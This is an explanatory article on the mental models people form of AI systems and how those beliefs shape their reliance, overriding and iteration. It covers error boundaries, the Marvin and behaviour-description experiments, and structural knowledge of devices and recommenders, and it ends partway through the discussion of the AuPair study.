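# Mental models people form of AI systems, and how they shape reliance, overriding and iteration

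## What a mental model of an AI system is and how researchers measure it

A mental model of an AI system is what a person believes about what the system does, how it works and where it fails. People use these beliefs to predict the system's behaviour, and the prediction guides whether they accept an output, replace it with their own judgement, or change their instructions and try again. The idea comes from psychology. Researchers in human-computer interaction took it up in the 1980s and now apply it to diagnostic software, chatbots and coding agents.

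Suppose software marks a possible nodule near the top of the left lung on a chest X-ray. The radiologist reading it thinks the mark sits where a rib crosses a blood vessel. She has seen the software mark such crossings before, and she believes it examines one image at a time, without the patient's earlier scans. Her beliefs about the software are part of her mental model of it. If she orders a follow-up scan because of the mark, she relies on the software, meaning she acts on its output. If she dismisses the mark and reports a clear lung, she overrides the software, replacing its output with her own decision.

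A developer's chatbot for an online shop keeps telling customers that they have thirty days to return goods, when the shop allows fourteen. She believes the chatbot overlooks instructions buried in a long prompt, so she moves the fourteen-day rule to the first line. The answer stays wrong, so she suspects an outdated policy page among the documents the chatbot searches, deletes the page and asks again. This is iteration, which means changing a prompt, instruction or system after seeing its output, then trying again. Each attempt follows from a belief about the cause, and a wrong belief wastes an attempt. If she had told a coding agent to find and fix the fault by itself, that would have been delegation, which means handing a task to the system instead of doing it oneself or giving it to another person.

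### Origins and neighbouring ideas

In *Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by building a small model of a situation in the mind and drawing conclusions from it, rather than by applying the rules of formal logic. Someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup can picture the row and see that the fork is left of the cup. Similarly, someone with a mental model of a machine can imagine an input and work out what the machine would do.

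Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, published a much less flattering account in the same year. After watching many kinds of people do many tasks, he concluded that their mental models are incomplete and that people have little ability to "run" them. The models are also unstable, because people forget details of a system they have not used for a while, and they blur together, because people confuse similar devices. Norman also called them unscientific, because people keep up superstitious habits that they know are unnecessary but that take little effort and save thought. A developer who ends every prompt with the same stock phrase, half suspecting that it does nothing, has this kind of habit. An inaccurate model can still be useful, and people put up with one as long as it gets them through the task.

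A functional model is knowledge of how to use a system and how it responds, while a structural model is knowledge of how it works inside. The radiologist has a functional model when she knows that the software tends to mark rib crossings, but she would need a structural model to say which feature of its training causes the error. UC Irvine's teaching notes, *Mental models*, recommend functional models for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, and add that people find structural models hard to acquire from use alone. The developer faces such a breakdown. She can see the wrong answer many times without learning that it comes from an old document.

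Wrong structural beliefs can cause harm even when everything seems to work. In their proposal for the workshop *MM/AI Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells version-control software which files to skip, but it doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reading them. The programmer may therefore unknowingly send passwords or private data to an outside company.

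Trust is an attitude towards a system, reliance is a behaviour, and a mental model is a set of beliefs. The three do not always match. A radiologist may distrust the software and still order a scan because her department requires one for every mark the software makes. Experimenters have not always distinguished between the terms. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of research methods, found that experimental protocols commonly lack a definition of trust, which makes results hard to compare and easy to overstate.

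Folk theories are closer to mental models. A folk theory is an informal explanation that circulates among users of a whole kind of technology, such as the idea that chatbots give better answers to polite people, whereas the developer's suspicion about one outdated page concerns a single system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that researchers often use "mental model", "folk theory" and "sensemaking" interchangeably. Sensemaking is the process of working out what a puzzling event means.

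### What the beliefs are about

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) divided the content of a mental model into three components. The study used Passcode, a game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. An AI agent called WordBot gave the hints. It was a neural network trained on word associations, with access to a database of common-sense facts.

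Global behaviour, the first component, covers how the agent acts across a whole game or many games. WordBot had no memory of earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess. Knowledge distribution covers which topics the agent handles well or badly. For WordBot, 11% of hints about food were bad, compared with 35% of hints about places. Local behaviour covers single outputs. For example, WordBot gave an antonym as a hint 11% of the time. For the radiologist, the three components correspond to whether the software compares scans over time, which diseases it detects well, and why it marked a particular spot.

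The researchers could not learn all of this from WordBot's design. The database recorded that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower, yet the hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". They had to study actual games to write what they call a conceptual model, an accurate account that experts build slowly and on purpose.

They then compared the beliefs of 89 online players with that account. Players who won at least as often as the median were less inclined to hold the false beliefs that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (an average rating of 3.9, against 4.6 among the rest) and remembered past games (3.6 against 4.4). But the less successful players gave higher average ratings on all seven questions, so part of the gap may come from a general readiness to credit WordBot with abilities. Winning may also have shaped the beliefs, rather than resulted from them.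 People who played ten rounds answered no differently from people who played five.

### Four outcomes of AI advice

A person's mental model of an AI system affects which of its outputs they accept. Each output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
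| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate override |

Calibration is the match between how often someone expects a system to be right and how often it is. Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose software answers "nodule" or "no nodule" on 100 X-rays and is right on 90. A radiologist who knows this figure, but not which ten answers are wrong, might accept 90 answers at random and reverse the other ten. On average, she accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and reverses 9 right answers and 1 wrong one. She ends up with 82 correct answers, fewer than the 90 she would get by accepting everything. To beat the software, she has to know something about which cases it gets wrong or have evidence of her own.

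The table also leaves out what the person thought beforehand. A radiologist who had already spotted a nodule and then agrees with the software is counted in the same cell as one who saw nothing and accepted its finding. To separate the two cases, experimenters have to record the person's judgement before showing the advice.

### What people build their models from

People hold beliefs about an AI system before they see any of its output. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reviewed studies that asked participants whose advice they would take in hypothetical situations. Participants preferred humans when the stakes were high and AI when the task seemed objective, but their answers depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. These beliefs are about AI in general and may poorly fit the system a person is using.

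People also form mental models from descriptions of a system, including instructions, training sessions, marketing and the system's own explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which initial instruction produces a first model and later experience refines it. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for product designers, advises telling new users what a product can do, what it cannot do and how it may change. It also warns that people who assume a product has human-like capabilities are more likely to expect things it cannot deliver.

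Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that when nobody explains the system, people typically work from the outputs they observe. But people learn little from an output unless they find out whether it was right. The developer knows the shop's policy and can check each answer in seconds. The radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy, and if she dismisses a mark and sends the patient home, she may never find out. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people who learn the consequences of their own decisions to rely on an AI develop richer models than people who only watch it perform. Someone who only watches may rightly think less of the AI for its errors without noticing that they would have made more themselves.

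Users' corrections also change how some AI products behave, so an accurate belief about a product may become false within months.

### How researchers find out what people believe

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they elicit mental models by getting people to express their reasoning in a form that others can examine. The methods are based on different definitions of a mental model.

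An interviewer might ask the developer why her chatbot gets the return period wrong. Interviews and written questions assume that people know what they believe and can put it into words. Hoffman and colleagues accept that people can do this with some guidance, but note that the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill and that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Asking someone for a full explanation can correct the overestimate, but it can also change the mental model the researcher wanted to record, because people learn by explaining.

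In a think-aloud study, participants talk while they use the system, and researchers assume that the relevant beliefs will come out in what they say. The method is good at catching surprise. Gero and colleagues asked 11 participants recruited from IBM to think aloud while playing Passcode, then sorted 100 of their remarks. The largest group, 18 remarks, concerned unexpected moves by the AI. Some players made up justifications for plainly unhelpful hints, while others blamed the AI at once and were slow to admit that they might have misread it. A questionnaire after the game could easily have missed both reactions. However, think-aloud studies require a great deal of transcription and analysis.

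In drawing tasks, people sketch the system or lay out its parts and connections. These tasks suit structural models because a diagram needs components, but a belief such as "it gets worse when the question is long" has no obvious place in one. Card sorting, in which people group concepts by similarity, shows how they relate the concepts but gives little information about their understanding of processes.

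Researchers who use comprehension questions assume that they have the right answers. Hoffman and colleagues show how to score a user's free explanation against an expert's, using a car's cruise control as the example. They break the expert's explanation into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as "control unit calculates car speed", and count how many of each the user also mentions. A user who names five of the concepts and two of the propositions scores 50% on concepts and 33% on propositions. The score measures completeness by the expert's standard, so a true and useful belief that the expert left out adds nothing to the score. An answer key is also harder to write for a large chatbot than for cruise control.

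Prediction tests come closest to the definition of a mental model because participants have to use theirs, for example to predict what the software will mark on a new X-ray. The test cases need to resemble the ones that matter, and Hoffman and colleagues want researchers to justify their choice. They also want participants to give a confidence rating and a reason for each prediction. Without the reasons, a participant can score 90% on a system that is right 90% of the time by always answering "it will be right", which shows no knowledge of the system's weaknesses. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards.

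Some researchers prefer to infer beliefs from behaviour. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for using gameplay data in addition to what players consciously report. Steyvers and Kumar recommend cognitive modelling, in which researchers fit a mathematical model of decision-making to people's choices. They also caution that people may learn when to follow an AI by trial and error, without forming any explicit picture of its abilities. If so, a mental model inferred from their choices would describe beliefs these people do not hold.

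Different methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They advise researchers to use more than one method. Given these two results, they also seem right to treat it as an open hypothesis that good performance indicates a good mental model.

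### Inconsistent definitions

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems, and found that researchers used the concept in different ways. Some studies evaluated what people understood about one system, while others explored lay theories about a whole class of systems. Some treated a mental model as an analogy with something familiar or as a picture of the system as a kind of person, and the distinction between functional and structural models does not cover these uses.

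Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, especially in work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. They offer nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately. Before AI research, scholars who used mental models to study complex systems such as businesses had already complained that explicit definitions of the term were rare and often contradicted one another.

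*Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025), a review of research on chatbots and voice assistants, traces much of people's frustration with these systems to a gap between what they expect and what they get. To measure that gap, researchers have to decide whether to ask about one assistant or AI in general, because the two require different questions. Experiments may also conflict because they measure mental models differently. If one finds that better mental models improve decisions and another finds no effect, the first may have tested participants' predictions of what the system would do, and the second may have scored their explanations of how it works.

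### Four views of what matters

Researchers disagree about which beliefs matter most for reliance, overriding and iteration, and about how much beliefs matter at all. Some argue that users mainly need to know the error boundary, the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Others argue that users need a structural model, because someone who knows how a system works can reason about cases they have never seen. A third group argues that the main influence is human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts human performance, such as how hard a task is for people, also predicts AI performance. Still others think mental models matter less than effort and errors of judgement such as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it.

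## First view: users need to know where the system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make the final decision after receiving a recommendation from an AI system. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to place a patient in a special, costly outpatient programme. The AI system, a classifier, predicts whether the patient will soon be back in hospital, and the doctor follows the prediction or overrides it. Bansal and colleagues accept that people hold many kinds of belief about such a system, but they single out as crucial the doctor's belief about which patients the classifier gets wrong.

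On this view, the doctor should decide whether to accept the classifier's prediction by considering how likely it is to be right for this patient and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Her other beliefs about the classifier, such as how its developers trained it, can improve her decision only by changing her estimate of that likelihood. Two doctors with opposite theories of how the classifier works should therefore act alike if they agree on how likely it is to be wrong about this patient. The doctor can't rely on average accuracy instead, because she can't tell from it which predictions to reject.

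### The error boundary

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's record, and h(x) for the system's output. Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function f that gives, for every input, whether the output is correct:

f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

The error boundary is different from the decision boundary, which separates inputs by the answer they get. If a classifier predicts which patients will return to hospital, its decision boundary separates the patients it predicts will return from those it predicts will not. Its error boundary separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and both groups can include patients with either prediction.

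The user's mental model is a second function, m(x') → {true, false}, which is true when the user expects the system to be right. Here x' is what the user can see, which may differ from what the system has. The doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, even though the record omits this, and the classifier may use recent test results that she hasn't read. She accepts a wrong prediction when m is true and f is false, and rejects a right one when m is false and f is true.

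Bansal and colleagues call this a simple definition and note that a fuller mental model could give a probability and take account of the system's output and stated confidence. The output matters if, for example, the nodule software never misses a nodule but often marks harmless spots. The radiologist can then safely accept a clear result but needs to check every mark. A radiologist whose mental model was based only on what the X-ray looks like would miss this distinction.

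### When to accept and when to override

In the experiments, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Overriding earned nothing and cost nothing. If p is the chance that the recommendation is right, accepting it earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

Accepting earns money on average only when p, the chance that the AI is right, is greater than 16/20, so a participant should accept only above 80%. At 85%, accepting earns 1 cent on average, and at 75% it loses 1 cent. More generally, if accepting a right recommendation gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L and overriding is free, the threshold is L/(G + L).

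Under these payoffs, a less accurate system can be the better one to work with. Suppose one system is right on 90 of 100 objects, and its errors follow no visible pattern. The best a person can do is accept everything, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents. A second system is right on only 85, but all 15 errors are on small circles. Someone who knows this can accept the other 85 recommendations and earn 340 cents, while someone who doesn't and accepts everything earns 100. The second system is therefore better only if the person learns where it fails. Bansal and colleagues advise developers who are choosing between two models to weigh any difference in accuracy against the mistakes that people will make with each.

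The 80% threshold is specific to this game. A radiologist who overrides the system acts on her own reading, which may be wrong, and one of her two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Suppose that missing a nodule is nine times as bad as ordering a needless scan, and that p is the chance that a mark is right once she has looked at the image herself. If a needless scan counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − p if she orders the scan and 9p if she dismisses the mark. She should order the scan whenever p is above 10%, even though she will think many of those marks are probably wrong. A yes-or-no mental model is too coarse for this, because she needs to distinguish marks with a 5% chance of being right from marks with a 20% chance.

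### What makes a boundary easy to learn

Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues discuss two properties of the boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, its dimensionality.

A parsimonious boundary is simple to state. If the system is wrong about young patients with low blood pressure, describing the boundary takes one combination of two features. If it is also wrong about older patients with high blood pressure, the description takes two combinations, so the boundary is less parsimonious. The doctor has to discover both combinations and remember which age goes with which blood pressure.

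Stochasticity is the extent to which errors deviate from the rule. If the classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it is right about one in ten of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who always applies the rule will still override some correct predictions.

Errors can look random because the outcome itself is partly unpredictable, or because the developers chose a simpler model that gets some cases near its decision boundary wrong. They can also look random because they depend on something the user can't see. Suppose the nodule software errs only when a rib crosses a vessel and the image was taken at a low X-ray dose. Unless radiologists know the dose, they can't predict which of these crossings the software will get wrong.

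Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. With three features that each take two values, there are 12 possible rules of the form "the system is wrong when one feature has this value and another has that value". With ten features there are 180. Extra features may make the system more accurate but its errors harder for people to work out.

### The Marvin experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with an online game set on an assembly line. Participants had to decide whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colours were defective. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. They then received feedback and saw their earnings. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and did not intend participants to learn it. To score well,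 participants had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

The researchers hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid an average of $20 an hour. To filter out spam, they removed the lowest-performing quarter of workers. This probably also removed people who tried to learn the boundary and failed, so the published results are likely to overstate how well the average player did.

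The remaining workers did learn, and the gap between their earnings and those of an imaginary player who always knew when Marvin was wrong shrank over the rounds. Learning could be uneven, as one worker's record shows. She saw three features per object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its advice about small blue circles and lost money more than once before overriding those too. Then she accepted the advice on another small red circle and lost again. She began treating all small circles alike only after that, and she made far fewer mistakes after about round 45 than before.

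Bansal and colleagues describe her early rule as over-fitted, meaning that it covered too few of the errors. The opposite mistake is to over-generalise, for example by overriding every small shape. In this game the narrow rule is more expensive, because each error it misses costs 16 cents, while each needless override loses only 4. But the researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices, and her last mistake on a red circle could just as well have been a lapse of attention.

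They tested parsimony by comparing boundaries made of one combination of two features, such as red and square, with boundaries made of two such combinations. Some features catch the eye more than others, so they gave different workers equivalent versions, such as blue and circle in place of red and square. Scores were higher with the single combination. They also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, as the argument about dimensionality predicts.

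One result fits less well. For a given number of visible features, people scored higher when a single combination contained more features, as in "small, red and square" compared with "small and red". The longer rule is less parsimonious by the researchers' definition, but they attribute the higher scores to its making the errors more specific. People did worse when they had to learn two separate rules instead of one.

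To test the effect of stochasticity, the researchers varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule and objects that did not. In three conditions, Marvin was always right about objects that did not fit the rule and wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of those that did. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all three, although noisier errors made the boundary harder to learn. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50% throughout.

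The payoffs may explain part of that contrast. The best strategy in all four conditions is to override objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. Accepting an object outside the rule always earns 4 cents in the first three conditions, but only 1 cent on average in the fourth, where Marvin has an 85% chance of being right about such an object. A worker in the fourth condition who gave up and pressed "compute" every time would have lost very little. The workers may have struggled to find the boundary or had little reason to look for it.

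The design also leaves out much of what makes overriding hard in practice. Participants had no expertise of their own, so they never had to weigh their judgement against Marvin's recommendation, and the button gave them the correct answer whenever they doubted Marvin. They also got feedback in every round, which many professionals do not. The experiments show that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results depending on the pattern of their errors. They also show that people can learn a short, regular boundary under favourable conditions, but not that a radiologist would learn one at work.

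Bansal and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers build systems with simple error boundaries, make errors less random, drop features that help neither the system nor the user, and avoid updates that introduce errors where users have learned to trust the system. The first two aims can conflict, because simplifying a boundary may make the errors more random. The researchers suggest that people could cope with a more complex boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarised errors as they occurred.

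In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) had people make decisions with AI teammates. They found that an accurate mental model of the teammates improved the decisions over time without slowing people down or adding to their workload.

There is still little research on the pattern of AI errors, as opposed to their number. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns. It starts from the same premise as Bansal and colleagues, that team performance depends on both the AI's accuracy and people's ability to detect its errors and understand its behaviour.

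One pattern that researchers have studied for longer is the balance between misses and false alarms. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Earlier work had suggested that one kind of error mainly affects how people respond to an alarm, while the other mainly affects how far they relax when there is none. The experiment tested whether this difference arises because one kind is easier to notice or because it damages trust more. Under either explanation, the number of errors alone would not be enough to predict what people do.

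### Telling people where a system fails

Marvin's users had to learn where it failed by losing money. Developers who already know where a system fails could tell its users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how a system performs on a particular subgroup of cases, such as a note that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They argue that developers often find weaknesses they cannot quickly fix, because new training data is expensive and repairing one fault may create others.

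They ran three experiments. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were truthful or written by someone who had never stayed there. In the second, they sorted satellite images into ten types of landscape, and in the third, they identified ten species of bird. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers together with behaviour descriptions. Each group had 25 people, for a total of 225 participants. The researchers excluded 13 for failing an attention check and three more whose accuracy was below 10%.

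The researchers used a simulated AI whose answers they had prepared in advance, so that everyone would see the same number of errors. The results therefore don't depend on the quality of AI in 2023. Each participant labelled 30 items. The simulated AI made one error on 20 ordinary items. It also had two weak subgroups of five items each, with three errors in one and four in the other. For reviews, the weak subgroups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For satellite images, one was clouds and glaciers and the other was meadows and golf courses. For birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. Participants in the third group saw a message with each item from a weak subgroup, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

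| Task | Differences in overall accuracy | Accuracy on the two described subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Descriptions beat working alone, by between 6 and 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval) | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | No significant differences | No significant differences |
| Birds | Descriptions beat working alone, by between 0 and 16 points | Woodpeckers: descriptions and working alone both beat the AI without descriptions. Wrens: no significant difference |

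In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who saw the AI's answers with behaviour descriptions and people who saw the answers without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions, so the results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that descriptions can significantly improve people's accuracy. In two tasks, participants who saw descriptions were more accurate than those who worked alone, but some of that advantage may have come from the AI's answers. With at most 25 people per group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect.

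The woodpeckers are the clearest success. People could tell the two species apart without help, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when a message warned them about the weakness. The view predicts this result, because participants had the knowledge to correct the errors and needed to know when to use it. In the bird task as a whole, people with descriptions were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

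Descriptions failed for different reasons in the other tasks. People sorting satellite images were already about 90% accurate without help, so they could spot the AI's errors themselves. In the review task, unaided accuracy was only 56%, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But the task had only two possible answers, so when the message put the AI's accuracy at 20%, giving the opposite answer every time would have been right on four of the five reviews. This is a problem for the view, because participants knew where the AI failed and, on average, still didn't override it correctly, even though the arithmetic was easy.

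Cabrera and colleagues also report an unexpected benefit. People who saw descriptions seemed to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was 95% accurate, perhaps because knowing which subgroups it failed on made it seem more dependable elsewhere. They describe this as the more consistent of the two effects. However, for ordinary items they report significant differences only between each AI group and the people working alone, which is weak evidence that the descriptions themselves increased reliance. The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

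Accuracy in the groups with descriptions improved during the review and bird tasks. In the review task, the fitted line rose about 0.6 percentage points per item, or roughly 18 points from the first item to the last. In the bird and satellite tasks, these groups also started more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, which suggests that descriptions can help new users avoid some early mistakes. The participants were crowd workers with little at stake, and the researchers caution that doctors or lawyers might notice failures sooner or respond to the descriptions differently.

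The wording may matter too. "20% accurate" and "wrong 80% of the time" describe the same weakness, but only the second mentions error. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute compared these two kinds of wording in an experiment set in a medical context. Emphasising the risk of error protected people's decisions more than emphasising accuracy did. A message that emphasised error might therefore have helped the people judging reviews.

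### Can anyone state the boundary of a general-purpose model?

Marvin judged objects with a handful of features, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text and performs thousands of tasks. Many of its outputs are not simply right or wrong, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Its inputs have no short list of features, and its boundary is likely to be complex and stochastic by the standards of Bansal and colleagues. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's "knowledge boundary" as dependent on the task, the subject and the prompt. A developer may therefore move the boundary she is trying to learn when she rewords her instructions.

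*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how leading language models apply legal rules, shows both the appeal of a short description of where a system fails and the difficulty of keeping one up to date. Every model tested was right every time in a set of 43 scenarios that offered several ways to meet a requirement. The models had trouble with nested exceptions, where one exception sits inside another. A short, useful warning for a lawyer would be "Check the answer when a rule has exceptions within exceptions."

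Yet several of the study's results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test software. The paper retracted one earlier finding because there was no script to reproduce it, and gives a fault in the testing software as the most plausible explanation for that finding. It concludes that accuracy depends on the model version, the surrounding software and the prompt format, and that at least one of these can change without notice. An accurate warning about where the system fails may therefore be out of date a month later.

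Defenders of the view can answer that people need a boundary only for the product they are using, not for the whole model. The developer's chatbot answers questions about one shop, using one prompt and one collection of documents. She can test it on a few hundred typical questions and may find that it fails mainly on policies that have changed recently. Her colleagues can recognise that boundary, and she can run the same questions again after every change. *TRUE* (2026), a method for explaining language models' reasoning, takes a similarly local approach. It groups problems that call for similar reasoning, then searches each group for failure modes, which are minimal conditions that make an error more likely, such as a particular feature of the problem's structure. The result resembles a separate parsimonious boundary for each kind of problem, with some randomness tolerated.

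The local approach requires people to judge an AI separately on each task, and they may not. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju) found that an AI's errors on one task affected how much people relied on it for another, unrelated task. Someone who catches a chatbot making up a quotation may stop using it for translation, where it is reliable. It is also unclear whether people can learn the uneven boundaries of current models, which fail on some easy tasks and succeed on some hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment with 577 people, participants used an AI less for drawing diagrams after seeing it make more errors. The experiment left open whether people pick up such uneven patterns more readily when the patterns are easy to learn.

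A more ambitious reply is that a general-purpose model's boundary can be stated in terms of what tasks demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026, rates tasks on 18 scales that cover abilities such as reasoning and areas of knowledge. A language model uses written guides to score each question on these scales, which gives a profile of the question's demands. The researchers then give many rated questions to the AI system under study and train a second program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's profile whether the system will answer correctly.

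The assessor made good predictions about individual questions. On new tasks and benchmarks, it did better than assessors that worked from the text without such profiles. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method by one of the institutions behind it, says that the profiles also link a system's failures to specific weaknesses. These results are good evidence that language models' errors follow a pattern, even when they look arbitrary to users.

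However, a boundary with 18 dimensions is far from "small circles", and no user could apply it in their head. Bansal and colleagues found that even a few extra features lowered scores. In practice, the assessor would have to hold the boundary and warn the user about individual questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this the job of the system itself. It counts predictability as one dimension of reliability, and asks whether an AI agent can recognise when it is likely to fail and hand the decision to someone else. The user's mental model would then only need to cover how far to trust the warnings.

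None of these replies helps much with iteration. Suppose the developer learns that her chatbot is usually wrong about returns. She now knows which answers to accept and which to check or pass to a colleague. But she still doesn't know whether to move the fourteen-day rule, delete a document or switch to another model, because the error boundary doesn't show what causes the failures.

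## Second view: users need to know how the system works

Suppose the developer knows how her shop's chatbot puts an answer together. A search program picks out the passages that best match the customer's question and sends them, along with her instructions, to a language model, which writes the reply. When the chatbot gives the wrong return period, she can therefore start by checking the search results. If the search program found the outdated policy page, she should delete the page. If it found only the current page, the fault lies in how the model used it, and she can revise her instructions. The check takes her a minute and may save several failed attempts.

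This is the main attraction of structural knowledge. It helps her decide what to change, which knowing the error boundary did not.

### Learning to operate a device

The idea has good experimental support for simple machines. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and indicators. Everyone had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Half had only this training. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise. They studied and had to pass a test on a diagram that showed power flowing from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and finally to the phasers.

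People who knew the mechanism learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for those who didn't. They later performed 80% of test trials correctly, compared with 67% for the others. Some procedures contained needless steps, and a week later people who knew the mechanism took the available shortcut 48% of the time, while the others did so 16% of the time. Learning the mechanism took 19 minutes and saved only about 13 minutes of training, so the benefit came afterwards, in what people remembered and could work out.

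In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers for the first time, when the minimum was seven. Four of the other five first found a procedure that needs only five actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. People without the diagram tried controls from left to right or worked through the combinations, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. By the last round, both groups were about equally efficient.

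Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only when people can use that knowledge to work out what to do. The knowledge can be shallow and incomplete, as a story about phasers is. Such knowledge has no value when the procedure is simple or well practised, which is why people can use a telephone without understanding the network. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras added that information about a system's overall function and general principles was not important.

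Knowing the mechanism also led people to make some errors. Among those who had studied the diagram, 28% of mistakes were giving up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work, compared with 5% of mistakes among the others. People also missed inferences that the diagram allowed. In one fault, an indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, so the phasers had to be broken and switching accumulators was pointless, but about 80% of the people who had studied the diagram still switched.

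### The argument from safety engineering

Safety engineers make a similar argument about operators of aircraft, medical devices and cars. An operator has to notice that a situation is becoming dangerous and intervene before harm occurs, so she can't rely on learning about each kind of failure by experiencing it. She needs to know enough about the system to foresee what it will do next. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understand its operating logic are better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who know only which buttons to press.

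The argument is strongest for machines that follow rules their operators can learn. Cruise control has few rules, and a driver who knows them can predict when it will brake. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and a user who knows that it writes a likely continuation of a text still can't tell whether its next sentence will be true. The argument therefore applies to AI only if people can learn something equally useful about an AI system.

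### Correcting a music recommender

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this with AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs for listeners. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then corrected it by rating songs, describing what was wrong with them or adding rules, such as never playing songs from the 1980s. The 62 participants, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, used AuPair for five days.

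All participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use AuPair. About half received another 15 minutes on how it worked. They learned, for example, that AuPair judged how similar artists were by comparing the words people used to describe their music, and that it gave more weight to distinctive words. A listener who knows this can infer that "Merseybeat" will steer a station more effectively than "oldies".

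The researchers scored the soundness of each mental model with six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. A right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1. The researchers multiplied this by a confidence value from 1 to 4, based on how many options the participant could rule out, and added up the results:

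soundness = Σ (correctness × confidence), from −24 to +24.

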